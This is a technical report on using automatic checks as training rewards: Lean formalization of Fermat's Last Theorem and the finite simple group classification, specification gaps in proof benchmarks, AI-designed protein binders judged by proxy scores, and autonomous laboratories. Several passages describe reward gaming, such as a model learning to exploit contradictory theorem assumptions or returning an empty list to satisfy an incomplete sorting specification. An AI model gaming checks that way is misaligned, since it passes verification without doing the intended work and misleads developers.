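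The agents followed a published account of Wiles's proof from 1995, so they did not have to discover the argument. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post by a mathematician who had been formalizing a more modern proof, notes that Fermat's Last Theorem was the only one left on a 20-year-old list of 100 formalization challenges. Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that a team of 1,000 agents reproduced the result two months later, using general tools instead of Prove2Me. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), formalizing the theorem with the new models took 30 hours.

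The company Axiom Math took on an even longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The classification lists all the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. Its original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles, so it is nicknamed "the enormous theorem". Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by engineers and mathematicians, wrote a Lean version of 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

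The work exposed many errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints or missing conditions, but 34 were noteworthy. The most serious was in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important part of the classification. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, a claim in a 1986 paper fails for the group PSL₂(49). The theorem is still true, as Cook (2026) points out in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, so the classification still holds. Axiom's team proved a new result to close the gap, with help from two experts on the classification.

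The faulty argument had been in print for 40 years. An expert can miss a false claim that sounds routine, but Lean's kernel will not accept it as a step in a proof. Formalization is therefore useful for checking human work as well as AI-written proofs.

### The right proof of the wrong theorem

When a wrong result passes Lean's check, the main reason is that the formal statement doesn't match what its author meant. Lean's kernel can't detect this mismatch, which is called the specification gap.

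An early version of a problem in CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, shows how a gap can arise. The problem concerns a sequence of letters W that repeats, and N is the length of its shortest repeating block. For "abababab…", N is 2. The formal version expressed "shortest" like this:

for every N′ < N, W does not repeat after N′ places

This allows N′ to be 0, which is easy to overlook. Every sequence matches itself when it moves by zero places, so every sequence "repeats after 0 places". The formal statement assumed that W does not, but no sequence can meet that assumption. Because a contradiction implies anything, a model could prove the required conclusion, or its opposite, in a line or two without reasoning about repeating sequences. Lean would correctly accept the proof. Requiring N′ to be greater than 0 fixes the statement.

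Other gaps come from Lean's own conventions. With the whole numbers from 0 upwards, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, because the type has no negative numbers. The statement

(a − b) + b = a

then fails when a is 2 and b is 3, because the left side is 3. The same statement about integers is true. Lean also defines 2/0 as 0, so a formula that makes no sense in ordinary mathematics can still have a value in Lean. A translator who forgets these conventions may write a false theorem or one that is true for the wrong reason.

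Gupta and Joshi's review of checkers cites an audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues with 4,833 findings about such problems. They ran automatic tests on five Lean benchmarks in 13 released versions, with about 10,000 problems in all. The 4,833 findings are warnings rather than a count of faulty problems, and the same problem can appear in several versions. Division by a number that might be zero produced 1,518 of the warnings, many of them harmless because the problem rules out zero somewhere the tests did not recognise.

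For 398 of the findings, the tests produced a proof of the error, such as a counterexample to the theorem or a contradiction in its assumptions. ProverBench, a benchmark of 325 problems, accounted for 208 of these. Its files often declared a statement as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. A model can then "prove" the statement by citing the axiom.

Faulty statements can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose 20 problems with proven faults, all unprovable as written. Two models solved none of them at first. After the researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. On ProofNet, correcting statements that were too weak lowered the models' scores. A benchmark with both kinds of fault could give a plausible average that hides the faults.

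The gap also affects research. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and volunteers have translated many of them into Lean. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, solved problem 124 by finding an easy proof of a weaker version than Erdős intended. Nobody had noticed the mistranslation until then. An unexpectedly short proof of a famous problem is a good reason to reread the formal statement.

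### Who checks the translation

A person has to read only the final statement and the definitions it uses. If one of the 29,511 theorems in the Fermat proof differs slightly from what its author intended, the agents may have wasted some work, but the final theorem is still proved as long as the kernel accepts every step.

How much a person must read to check that a formal statement says what was intended depends on the theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to state with powers and addition, and a reader can quickly spot a missing condition. For example, if the numbers could be zero, 0³ + 1³ = 1³ would refute it. The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to read because its list includes 26 sporadic groups and 16 infinite families of groups of Lie type, all of which need formal definitions. A mistake in one of these definitions could change the theorem without causing an error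 in Lean.

Models can help compare formal statements with the originals, but they raise many false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested this on 92 problems with known answers. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. It was much worse at spotting formal statements that misrepresent the original than ones that leave something out.

People make mistakes here too. One ProofNet exercise concerns a finite-dimensional vector space, and its formal version omits "finite-dimensional". Under Lean's standard axioms, the result also holds for infinite-dimensional spaces, so a proof of the more general formal version would also prove the exercise. Ammanamanchi and colleagues nevertheless list the omission as a fault and call the condition essential.

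An imperfect translation may do less harm in training than in research, because a model that correctly proves a slightly different theorem has still practised writing proofs. The exception is a fault that makes many statements easy in the same way. If many training statements had contradictory assumptions, for example, a model could learn to look for contradictions first, much as the models in the arithmetic experiments learned to write "python". Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

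Gupta and Joshi report a result that bears on the harm from mistranslation. A model answered ordinary mathematics questions, and its most frequent answer earned a reward only if a second stage could translate it into Lean and prove it there. About 15% of the answers that passed this check were wrong. Training still worked almost as well as with the correct answers. One model averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks with the Lean check and 35.56 with an answer key.

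### Proofs about programs

Theorems can also be about programs. Suppose somebody wants to prove that a sorting program works, and specifies only that its output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

A student rewarded for proving only the first property could learn to return an empty list. Unlike an error in one mathematical statement, this trick would work on every task with the same incomplete specification. More proof attempts would not expose it, because the proof would be correct.

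Automatic tools have proved simple properties of software for years. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* says that such tools run a billion times a day in the security controls of Amazon's storage service. They are quick and predictable, but they handle only statements in a restricted logical language. For more complicated properties, people have had to write proofs with a proof assistant. Verifying the operating system kernel seL4 this way took about 20 person-years.

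Models can now write some of these proofs, as they did for the open-source libraries mentioned earlier. The guarantee depends on the proof's exact terms. For example, a proof might show that certain test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error, which happens when a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. But the proof might cover only inputs up to a fixed size and assume that each program does one thing at a time.

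A bug could remain if it appears only with larger inputs or when two parts of a program change the same data at once. The proof covers only the test programs, not every program that might use the library.

Whether a proof like this helps a student overtake its teacher depends on the property being proved. Memory safety is a good target because programmers largely agree on what it means, and the same specification applies to many programs. A bug fix needs its own specification, which can be as hard to write as a good test. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that even the seL4 team had to revise its specifications many times before they matched the intended behaviour.

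### Hard theorems and useful ones

Checking a proof takes little computing time. The training run by He and colleagues made 32 attempts to prove each of 9,600 statements, which required 307,200 checks. If each check had taken 15 seconds, the checks would have taken 1,280 hours on one processor, or about 13 hours on 100.

Writing the proof can cost far more. Anthropic's agents produced about six billion tokens for the Fermat proof. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, that would cost $240,000, not counting the text the agents read. Eight attempts would cost nearly $2 million and give eight verdicts, all of which might be "not proved".

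Models also rarely prove hard theorems, so most groups of attempts at them earn no reward. He and colleagues avoided this problem by selecting statements that earlier researchers had proved with a search that used a great deal of computation. This method works for training a weak model to catch up, but it can't be applied to theorems that nobody has proved.

Breaking a theorem into smaller ones is a more promising answer. The Fermat proof gives a developer 29,511 theorems to train on, which at the same price cost about $8 each on average. Lean can check each one separately, so a model can learn from partial progress on a theorem it can't yet prove. But a person or a model must choose the smaller theorems. The published proof provided most of the plan for Fermat, but an open problem has no such guide, and a model could prove hundreds of true statements without getting closer to the goal.

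Lean does not measure how interesting a theorem is. It accepts a proof that 1,000,001 is odd just as it accepts one that settles a famous conjecture. A model rewarded only for the number of theorems it proved would get the most reward by proving easy ones, so people still have to choose the goals or find a way to score them. In the Fermat project, people chose the theorem and sometimes told the agents which part to do next.

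The kernel also doesn't check whether a proof is useful to other mathematicians. Anthropic says that most of the Fermat proof is machine-written and not yet in a form that Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, would accept. By contrast, Axiom designed its next project for reuse. *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a 16-million-line Lean version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, and other projects can import definitions and theorems from the Lean version. Libraries like this make later translations easier because they leave fewer definitions to write from scratch.

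### A student that passed its teacher

At least one student model, Goedel-Prover, has surpassed its teacher at writing Lean proofs. The teacher, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, is the same size. Goedel-Prover's developers first collected the teacher's proofs that Lean had accepted. They trained a new model on those proofs, used it to prove more theorems, and repeated the process several times. This extends the method of keeping only accepted answers, because the student also learned from its own successful proofs.

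Kim and Yun list scores for both models with 32 tries per problem.

| Model | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 before reinforcement learning | 46.2% | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, the teacher | 48.0% | 16.0% |
| Goedel-Prover, the student | 56.9% | 15.6% |

The student's lead on MiniF2F is 8.9 points, or about 22 of the 244 test problems. That is far more than the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.4 points or less. Some MiniF2F statements are faulty, but both models' accepted proofs are valid proofs of the statements as written. The lead is therefore more trustworthy than the 2.3-point lead in *SWE-growth*, where the tests could have accepted wrong patches from either model.

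On ProofNet, however, the student was no better than its teacher. One likely reason is that the student practised mainly on contest-style problems, which are closer to MiniF2F than to the university mathematics in ProofNet. A reliable checker let the student go beyond its teacher's proofs, but its progress still depended on which theorems its developers gave it to prove.

The lead also reflects skill at writing Lean, which is not quite the same as skill at mathematics. A model can improve by learning which tactics finish routine calculations, without finding any new ideas. Researchers could separate the two skills by having experts grade both models' ordinary-language proofs of the same problems.

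These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, observes that people no longer need to write Lean code because AI can generate it. Anthropic used a general-purpose model for the Fermat proof, but its account of the project doesn't compare the model with a teacher. The proof shows that such models can produce enormous formal arguments, but not whether training on the results of Lean's checks let them surpass a stronger model.

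## Protein designs that must be tested in a laboratory

No program can yet reliably predict the physics that determines whether a new protein will bind to a particular molecule, so somebody has to make the protein and measure its binding. Lean, by contrast, can check a proof in seconds because the text contains all the information required.

A protein is a chain of amino acids. There are 20 common kinds of amino acid, and their order determines the shape the chain folds into. Many medicines work by attaching to a protein in the body, called the target, and blocking it. For example, some cancer cells use a protein called PD-L1 to evade the immune system, and a drug that covers the right part of PD-L1 can stop this. Designing a binder, a protein that attaches to the target, requires finding a chain that folds into a shape that fits the target. A chain of only 60 amino acids has about 10⁷⁸ possible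 sequences, which is too many to test them all.

### From a design to a binding test

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, describes how a general-purpose language model, GPT-6.2, designed small binders for five targets. The main experiment went like this:

1. The researchers gave GPT-6.2 the target's three-dimensional structure and marked where the binder should attach.
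2. GPT-6.2 wrote and ran code to construct the shape of a small protein that would fit there.
3. SolubleMPNN, a specialised model, chose amino acids that should fold into that shape.
4. Other specialised models filtered the candidates.
5. The protein company Onava made 322 of the designs and tested whether they bound.

Onava detected binding for 35 designs, a hit rate of 10.9%. *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號* (羅, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, lists 18 hits on the target IL-17A, eight on VEGF-A, five on PD-L1, three on IL-7Rα and one on TrkA. If each target had an equal share of the designs, the hit rates ranged from 28% for IL-17A to less than 2% for TrkA.

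In a second experiment, GPT-6.2 wrote new amino-acid sequences for proteins that already bound their targets. The table combines figures from 羅 and from 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report.

| Task | Designs tested | Designs that bound | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New binders for five targets | 322 | 35 | 11% |
| New sequences for a binder of MDM2 | 88 | 75 | 85% |
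| New sequences for a binder of VEGF-A | 42 | 26 | 62% |
| New sequences for a binder of PD-1 | 59 | 8 | 14% |
| New binding loops for six nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 | 70% |
| New sequences for parts of five antibody drugs | 272 | 179 | 66% |

Redesign is mostly easier because the original shape is known to fit.

The 11% hit rate is for the whole procedure, which includes SolubleMPNN and the filters as well as GPT-6.2. 凤凰网 points out that it is lower than the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model that generates protein shapes. GPT-6.2 also did slightly worse than RFdiffusion on MotifBench, a benchmark scored by computer. A newer internal OpenAI model did better, with 43.7% of its designs meeting the criteria compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's, but that result has not yet been tested in a laboratory.

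Hit rates from different studies are hard to compare because some targets are much easier than others. *Latent-X* (2025), for example, reports rates from 10% to 64% for small binders designed by a single specialised model.

*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes a larger experiment at Anthropic in which specialised models generated the protein shapes. Two versions of Claude worked from a 16,000-word protocol, without human help on any design decision. They researched each target, chose where to bind it, installed and ran open-source design programs, and ranked 30 designs per target. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound their targets, including at least one for 14 of the 15 targets.

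On VEGF-A and IL-7Rα, which both studies targeted, Claude's hit rates were 60% and 54%. GPT-6.2's were roughly 12% and 5%, again assuming equal shares. The laboratories and selection methods differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the specialised generators, but those generators probably produce better shapes than GPT-6.2 does.

### Scores that stand in for the experiment

Both studies used a cheap proxy to decide which designs to make. A structure predictor such as AlphaFold predicts from their sequences how a binder and its target fit together. It also estimates the error in its prediction, and designers treat a low estimated error as a sign that the pair will bind.

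One common score, ipSAE, uses the predictor's estimate of the error, e, in the relative position of two amino acids on opposite sides of the interface. Each such pair contributes

1 / [1 + (e/d)²]

where d is a distance that depends on the size of the interface. An error of zero contributes 1, an error equal to d contributes 0.5, and an error of 3d contributes 0.1. The score averages these contributions, so it lies between 0 and 1. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) describes a strict version that calculates the score from binder to target and from target to binder, then keeps the lower value.

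To measure how well a score predicts binding, researchers use it to rank a target's designs from best to worst. For each design that binds, they calculate the share of designs from the top of the ranking down to that one that bind. The average of these shares is called the average precision. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and roughly the hit rate (the share of all designs that bind) for a random one. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* reports results for 3,532 designs against 13 targets, and 391 of these designs had bound in earlier laboratory tests. The average precision was 0.55 for AlphaFold 3, 0.62 for the newer ESMFold2-Fast, and 0.66 for a combination of three predictors.

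Claude ranked its designs mainly by that combination. In the three largest campaigns, 49% of its first-ranked designs bound their target, compared with 28% of all 30 designs per target. A laboratory that tested only the first choices would have needed about two tests to find each binder instead of nearly four. Laboratories usually test only the best-scoring candidates, so *ProtDBench* (2026) compares predictors by the hit rate among the top 1% of designs.

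The scores were much less useful for telling whether a whole set of designs would fail. After the tests, Shanehsazzadeh rescored all the designs, using the same settings for each.

| Target | Designs that bound | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| VEGF-A | 54 of 90 | 0.72 |
| Nipah virus protein G | 19 of 90 | 0.72 |
| BBF-14 | 3 of 90 | 0.68 to 0.70 |
| 15-PGDH | 1 of 30 | 0.68 to 0.70 |
| MBP | 0 of 90 | 0.68 to 0.70 |

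Ninety designs meant to bind MBP, a bacterial protein that binds the sugar maltose, failed to do so in a laboratory test. A known MBP binder did bind in the same test, so the test worked. The predictors gave the 90 failed designs about the same confidence scores as the designs for VEGF-A, most of which bound. This error is systematic, and training a model on the scores would not push it to change its approach to MBP.

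The scores also barely predict how tightly a design binds. Among Claude's 354 binders, the rank correlation between score and binding strength was only 0.16. The correlation may be even weaker for antibodies. *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Computational Models for Antibody–Antigen Binding Affinity* (2025) found that two common confidence scores from AlphaFold 3 had average correlations of −0.02 and −0.06 with measured strength, and that the best of the three predictors reached only 0.13.

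Even deciding whether an antibody binds at all is difficult. *Revisiting Structure-Based Filtering for AI-Designed Antibodies* (2026) set each score's threshold to accept 10% of the designs that did not bind. At that setting, one AlphaFold 3 score accepted only 15% of the designs that did bind, for a J of about 0.05. The same kind of score from a newer predictor, Protenix-v2, accepted 30%, for a J of 0.2. If 11% of the designs bind, the AlphaFold score would raise the hit rate among accepted designs to 16%, and the Protenix score to 27%. The Protenix filter is worth having, but it discards 70% of the binders.

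Small changes in set-up can also change a score greatly. *Computational De Novo Design of Miniprotein Candidate Neutralizers* (2026) scored the same 50 designs in two ways. The predictor's average confidence in the binder's structure was 30 out of 100 when it had only the sequences, and 86 when it started from the designed arrangement of binder and target. The study treats the low score as an artefact, which is plausible, but a developer who had used only the sequences would have thrown away designs for no good reason.

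### Searching for higher scores

Some programs go further and search for designs that score well. *Latent Generative Search unlocks de novo Design of Untapped Biomolecular Interactions* (2026) describes the loop in Nvidia's Proteina-Complexa. The generator proposes a candidate, a structure predictor or another program gives it a reward, and the search drops the candidate or creates variations on it. *Scaling Atomistic Protein Binder Design with Generative Pretraining and Test-Time Compute* (2026) sets the pass mark for the same system's designs. The predictor's confidence in the structure must exceed 90 out of 100, its estimated error across the interface must be below 7, and the predicted binder must lie within 1.5 ångströms of the designed one. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre.)

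Optimising against a predictor can find real binders. An automated workflow built on Proteina-Complexa produced ten designs for the target TREM2, and nine bound, though TREM2 is an easy target and 80% of Claude's designs bound it. Biohub, the research organisation that developed ESMFold2, presents the predictor as a design tool too. *ESMFold2 and ESM-C*, from Tamarind Bio, a company that hosts the model, reports hit rates of up to 70% for small binders when the search used more computing.

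A score is less informative about designs that were selected with it, because they all score well. Claude filtered its designs with three predictors. On the remaining designs, those three reached an average precision of 0.52, where chance was 0.31. Seven other predictors, which were not used in Claude's ranking score, reached 0.57. The difference is small, but it suggests keeping some predictors out of the search and using them to check its results.

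Such a check is weaker when the designer and the scorer share a model. The *Miniprotein* study compared conventional designs with those from BindCraft, a program that optimises binders against AlphaFold 2. The best of 972 conventional designs had an ipSAE of 0.297, below the required 0.60. But the study also calculated ipSAE with AlphaFold 2, so BindCraft's advantage could have come from using the same model for design and scoring. The study therefore compared contact area and the number of hydrogen bonds, and BindCraft's designs were still ahead. These measurements make the comparison fairer, but neither shows that a design binds.

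These studies optimised individual designs and did not train a model on the scores. Training could exploit a predictor's faults more, because a feature that wrongly raises the predictor's score on one target may do so on many, like the word "python" in the arithmetic experiments. In an account of earlier work with the company Retro Biosciences, OpenAI calls computer-only evaluations of protein models "often of limited value" because better scores may not carry over to real use.

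### Errors in the laboratory

The companies Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience independently tested Claude's designs. Adaptyv fixed each design to a sensor and usually passed the target over it at five increasing concentrations. If a design binds, the signal rises in a curve as the target attaches and falls as the target comes off. Twist first attached each design to part of an antibody, then fixed it to a sensor and usually tested six concentrations of the target.

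The companies' verdicts agreed on 89% of the 1,235 designs that both measured. In one disagreement, Twist's data for a Nipah virus design looked like weak binding, but the same signal appeared with an unrelated protein, so it was a false positive. In another, Adaptyv could not produce a TREM2 design, while Twist produced it and found that it bound. Another target clumped together during the tests, and 120 designs got no usable verdict from either company.

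Binding is itself a proxy for whether a design would work as a medicine. 羅 notes that OpenAI's tests do not show whether the designs bind only their intended target, remain stable, have the desired biological effect, or would be safe and effective as treatments. Shanehsazzadeh also reports no tests of biological activity. Nobody determined the structure of any of Claude's designs, so a design may bind somewhere other than the intended site.

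### How many tests a comparison needs

Finding one binder takes few tests. If each design has an 11% chance of binding, the chance that 26 independent designs all fail is

0.89²⁶ ≈ 0.05

so 26 designs give about a 95% chance of at least one success. The number depends heavily on the target. With the rough rates for GPT-6.2 above, ten designs would be enough for IL-17A, but TrkA would need about 190.

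The designs also have to be independent, and variants of one shape are not. In one campaign, Claude Opus 4.8 found eight binders for the target TNFα, all variants of a single shape. If that shape had not fitted, all eight would probably have failed.

Showing that a student is better than its teacher takes far more tests. Suppose the teacher's hit rate is p₁ = 11% and the student's is p₂ = 15%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and at most a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. The number of tests needed for each model is then about

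(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

which comes to roughly 1,100, or 2,200 in total. That is nearly seven times as many designs as Onava tested in OpenAI's main experiment.

Errors in the test further increase the number of tests needed. If the test accepts 95% of binders and 5% of other designs, its J is 0.9, and the measured gap shrinks from 4 points to 3.6. Each model then needs about 1,700 tests.

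In Anthropic's data, each model designed for all the targets in one 48-hour session, and Claude Mythos Preview had a hit rate of 26.7% while Opus 4.8 had 22.6%, with 390 designs each. A gap that size could easily be luck, and confirming it would take about 1,700 designs per model. Even that would not settle which model is better, because Shanehsazzadeh ran each combination of model, format and target only once, and separate campaigns on the same target could differ widely.

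A large improvement takes far fewer tests to detect. If a student had a hit rate of 25% and its teacher had one of 11%, about 115 tests of the student's designs would be enough to show that the student was better.

The two models' designs should also go through the same test at the same time, because the same design can give different results when it is measured again. The winning design in an open competition to bind the target RBX1 had a dissociation constant of 26 nanomolar (lower means tighter binding), but 45 nanomolar when Anthropic had it remade and measured beside Claude's designs. Claude's best design measured 3.9 nanomolar on the same plate, so its lead was far larger than this variation.

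### Too slow and expensive for ordinary training

The training example near the start of this report needed 80,000 verdicts, about 56 times the 1,440 designs in the Anthropic study. At $100 per binding test, those verdicts would cost $8 million, and the 2,200 tests for comparing student and teacher would cost $220,000.

Structure predictors are fast enough to process 80,000 designs. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* gives median times of 1.6 seconds per design for ESMFold2-Fast and 9.1 seconds for AlphaFold 3. Run one after another, 80,000 predictions would take about 36 hours with ESMFold2-Fast and just over eight days with AlphaFold 3.

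Producing a good candidate costs money too. Anthropic allowed $50,000 of computing for a campaign of 420 designs, or about $120 per design, and $10,000 for a campaign of 30, or about $330 per design. Much of that computing went into generating and scoring candidates that nobody made.

Delay may be a bigger obstacle than price. Each exposure in the binding test lasts only five minutes, but somebody first has to make the DNA and produce the protein. If a round took three weeks from order to result, the 400 training steps in Zhang's experiment with programming exercises would take 23 years, with one round per step. A developer could instead test 8,000 designs in each of ten rounds and finish in 30 weeks, but the model would get only ten chances to learn from its results and try something new. Automated laboratories, which the next section covers, could shorten each round.

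Many of the test results would also teach the model nothing, because a group of designs gives no signal when all of them fail. With a hit rate of 11%, a group of eight would fail entirely 39% of the time. For a target as hard as TrkA, that would happen about 88% of the time.

### What the student gets from its teacher

A student model can learn a lot about method by imitating a model like Claude. About two-thirds of Anthropic's protocol covers how to run a long project, including how to divide work among agents, keep to a budget and verify results. The campaign records also show how Claude chose binding sites and combined design programs. A student that learned these methods could run its own campaign.

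The student can also inherit the teacher's knowledge of past experiments. Claude's reading list included results from four of the six design competitions whose targets it worked on. But the teacher's designs for a new target contain no new measurements. Claude delivered 90 high-scoring designs for MBP, and a student that imitated them would learn to make more designs that don't bind, a problem that only laboratory results reveal.

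Anthropic has published its designs and their binding results, so a developer could train a student on only the 354 designs that bound. The same kind of filtering worked for image generation, but here the check is a laboratory experiment. The set is small, and three easy targets account for almost half of it. In addition, 95% of the binders consist of helices, without the flat sheets found in many natural proteins. A student trained on them might become more reliable on easy targets but learn little about hard ones.

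The results could be more useful for improving the proxy. A few thousand measurements are too few for ordinary reinforcement learning, but they were enough for Anthropic to choose a better combination of predictors, which Claude then applied to every candidate it scored. A student could practise with such a score tens of thousands of times and send only its best designs to a laboratory. Each round of tests would show where the score was wrong, and the developer could correct it before the next round of training.

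To test whether the student designs proteins better than its teacher, researchers would need targets that neither model had practised on. If the teacher's hit rate were 27%, like Claude's, and the student's were 37%, about 340 designs from each would be enough to detect the difference, slightly fewer than the 390 per model in Anthropic's comparison.

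## Laboratories that run and read their own experiments

Robots can run experiments day and night, and software can interpret the results and choose what to try next. This has only partly removed the delay that makes laboratory results hard to train on. One automated laboratory tested thousands of mixtures at a time, but each round still took weeks. Another worked much faster by using software to identify what it had made, but chemists disputed most of the identifications.

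### A cheaper protein in six rounds

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells. It uses lysate, the contents of broken-open bacteria, which still include the machinery that builds proteins. The other ingredients are salts, amino acids, an energy source and DNA that encodes the protein. Small changes to the mixture can greatly affect how much protein it makes.

Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used GPT-5 to look for a cheaper mixture. Each round went as follows:

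1. GPT-5 designed plates of 384 small wells. A plate held 78 mixtures, with four copies of each, plus controls.
2. A program rejected designs that the robots could not carry out.
3. Robots filled the wells and usually left them to react for 20 hours.
4. An instrument measured how brightly each well glowed, because the product was a green fluorescent protein.
5. GPT-5 analysed the yields and designed the next round.

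| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 started with no results |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Some ingredients that GPT-5 had asked for |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet access, analysis software, a paper on the previous record, and better DNA and lysate |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Results from round 4 |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | A checklist written by experts for choosing among GPT-5's designs |

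The rounds in the table add up to 480 plates and about 28,000 mixtures, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports 580 plates and more than 36,000 mixtures for the whole project.

The best mixture produced the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698. It cost roughly $1,280 per litre instead of $1,676 and yielded 27% more protein, and these two changes contributed about equally to the reduction. Most of the saving per litre came from using less lysate and DNA, but GPT-5 did not choose those amounts, because the robots added the same standard amounts of both to every well.

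It's hard to tell how much of the higher yield was due to GPT-5, because people improved the DNA and lysate just before round 4, when GPT-5 also got its new tools and the paper. The comparison also relies on the yield the previous record-holders reported, not on a new side-by-side test of both mixtures.

People also wrote the robots' instructions, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and bought the ones GPT-5 suggested. When GPT-5 noted that copies of the same mixture gave very different yields, they changed several stock solutions so that the robots would measure more accurately. They tested the final candidates by hand in small tubes.

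The tube tests mattered because the record was for tubes, where more oxygen reaches the mixture and yields are higher. Plate yield was therefore a proxy, and not a very good one among the six finalists. The cheapest finalist in tubes had the lowest yield on plates, and the one with the highest plate yield came fifth on cost in tubes.

Smith and colleagues also tried a proxy that needed no laboratory. In the first three rounds, another language model scored GPT-5's designs to help choose which to test. They could not establish that the scores helped. The best mixtures came from designs with both high and low scores, and costs kept falling when they chose designs at random in rounds 4 and 5.

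### Cheap tests and slow rounds

Each well held 20 microlitres, so at $1,280 per litre its ingredients cost about 2.6 cents, and testing four copies of a mixture used about ten cents' worth. The ingredients for 80,000 such tests would cost about $8,000, compared with $8 million for protein-binding tests. Plates, robots and staff would add to this, but automation can make some laboratory tests cheap enough for training.

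The robots mainly increased the number of tests in each round and did much less to shorten the delay. The six rounds took six months. The last three took two of those months, or about 20 days each, of which the reaction took only 20 hours. Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, an investor's summary of the views of Ginkgo's chief, Jason Kelly, credits the result to running experiments around the clock and iterating continuously, but the lab averaged only one round a month.

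More tests per round can't fully replace more rounds, because the results of a round arrive together. In round 6, mixtures with very high phosphate made almost no protein. GPT-5 could act on that result only in a later round, no matter how many of the 128 plates contained such mixtures.

As a simplified example, suppose a model tests random variations on its best mixture, and their effects on yield follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5%. After each round, it keeps the best variation and starts the next round from it.

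| Tests per round | Rounds | Time at 20 days per round | Expected gain in yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 20 days | 13% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 20 days | 19% |
| 100 | 2 | 40 days | 27% |
| 100 | 3 | 60 days | 43% |

Two rounds of 100 tests achieve more than one round of 10,000. The model would need about ten million tests to reach 27% in a single round. The example assumes that later variations help as much as earlier ones, which is optimistic, and that measurements are exact.

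After the changes to the stock solutions, measurements of copies of the same mixture typically varied by about 17%, so an average of four copies had a standard error of about 8.5%. If all 78 mixtures on a plate were equally good, the best would still appear about 20% better than it was, by luck. Retesting the leading mixtures reduces this error but takes another round.

Shorter rounds would help more than larger ones. The last three rounds used 238 plates in two months. If the laboratory could prepare, run and measure a round in a day, the same plates would be enough for 60 rounds of about 310 mixtures each. GPT-5 could then adjust its experiments 60 times instead of three.

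Smith and colleagues consider their nearly 150,000 data points enough to support reinforcement learning. A developer could train a model on them, but the model would be learning from GPT-5's attempts, and it would still have to wait for another round of experiments to test each new idea of its own.

### A faster laboratory that made powders

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, ran a much faster loop. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the lab started from a list of compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. Models trained on published recipes chose starting powders and a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them, ground up the product and measured it with X-rays. If little of the target compound had formed, the software chose another recipe.

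A-Lab tried 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day. Most samples needed four hours at full temperature and an eight-minute X-ray scan, so the lab could use the result of a failed recipe to choose the next one during the same campaign. These follow-up recipes improved the results for nine targets, including six that the first recipes had not produced at all. The original paper reported 41 new compounds out of 58 targets.

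This speed depended on software that could determine what each powder contained. A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, so a powder produces a pattern of peaks. One program identified the compounds most likely to be present. Another calculated the pattern those compounds should give and adjusted details, such as the spacing of the atoms, until the calculated pattern matched the measured one. Szymanski and colleagues had trained the second program by reinforcement learning to minimize the mismatch.

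### The dispute over what A-Lab made

Chemists began to question the results soon after publication. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a group from Princeton and University College London re-examined the X-ray patterns and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They focused on 36 samples that the original paper classed as full successes, two of which had needed human help.

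| Problem | Samples affected |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fitted too poorly to be meaningful | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit was not the predicted one | 8 |
| There was no evidence of the predicted atomic order, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The compound was correctly identified but already known | 3 |

Some samples had several of these problems, and only one had none.

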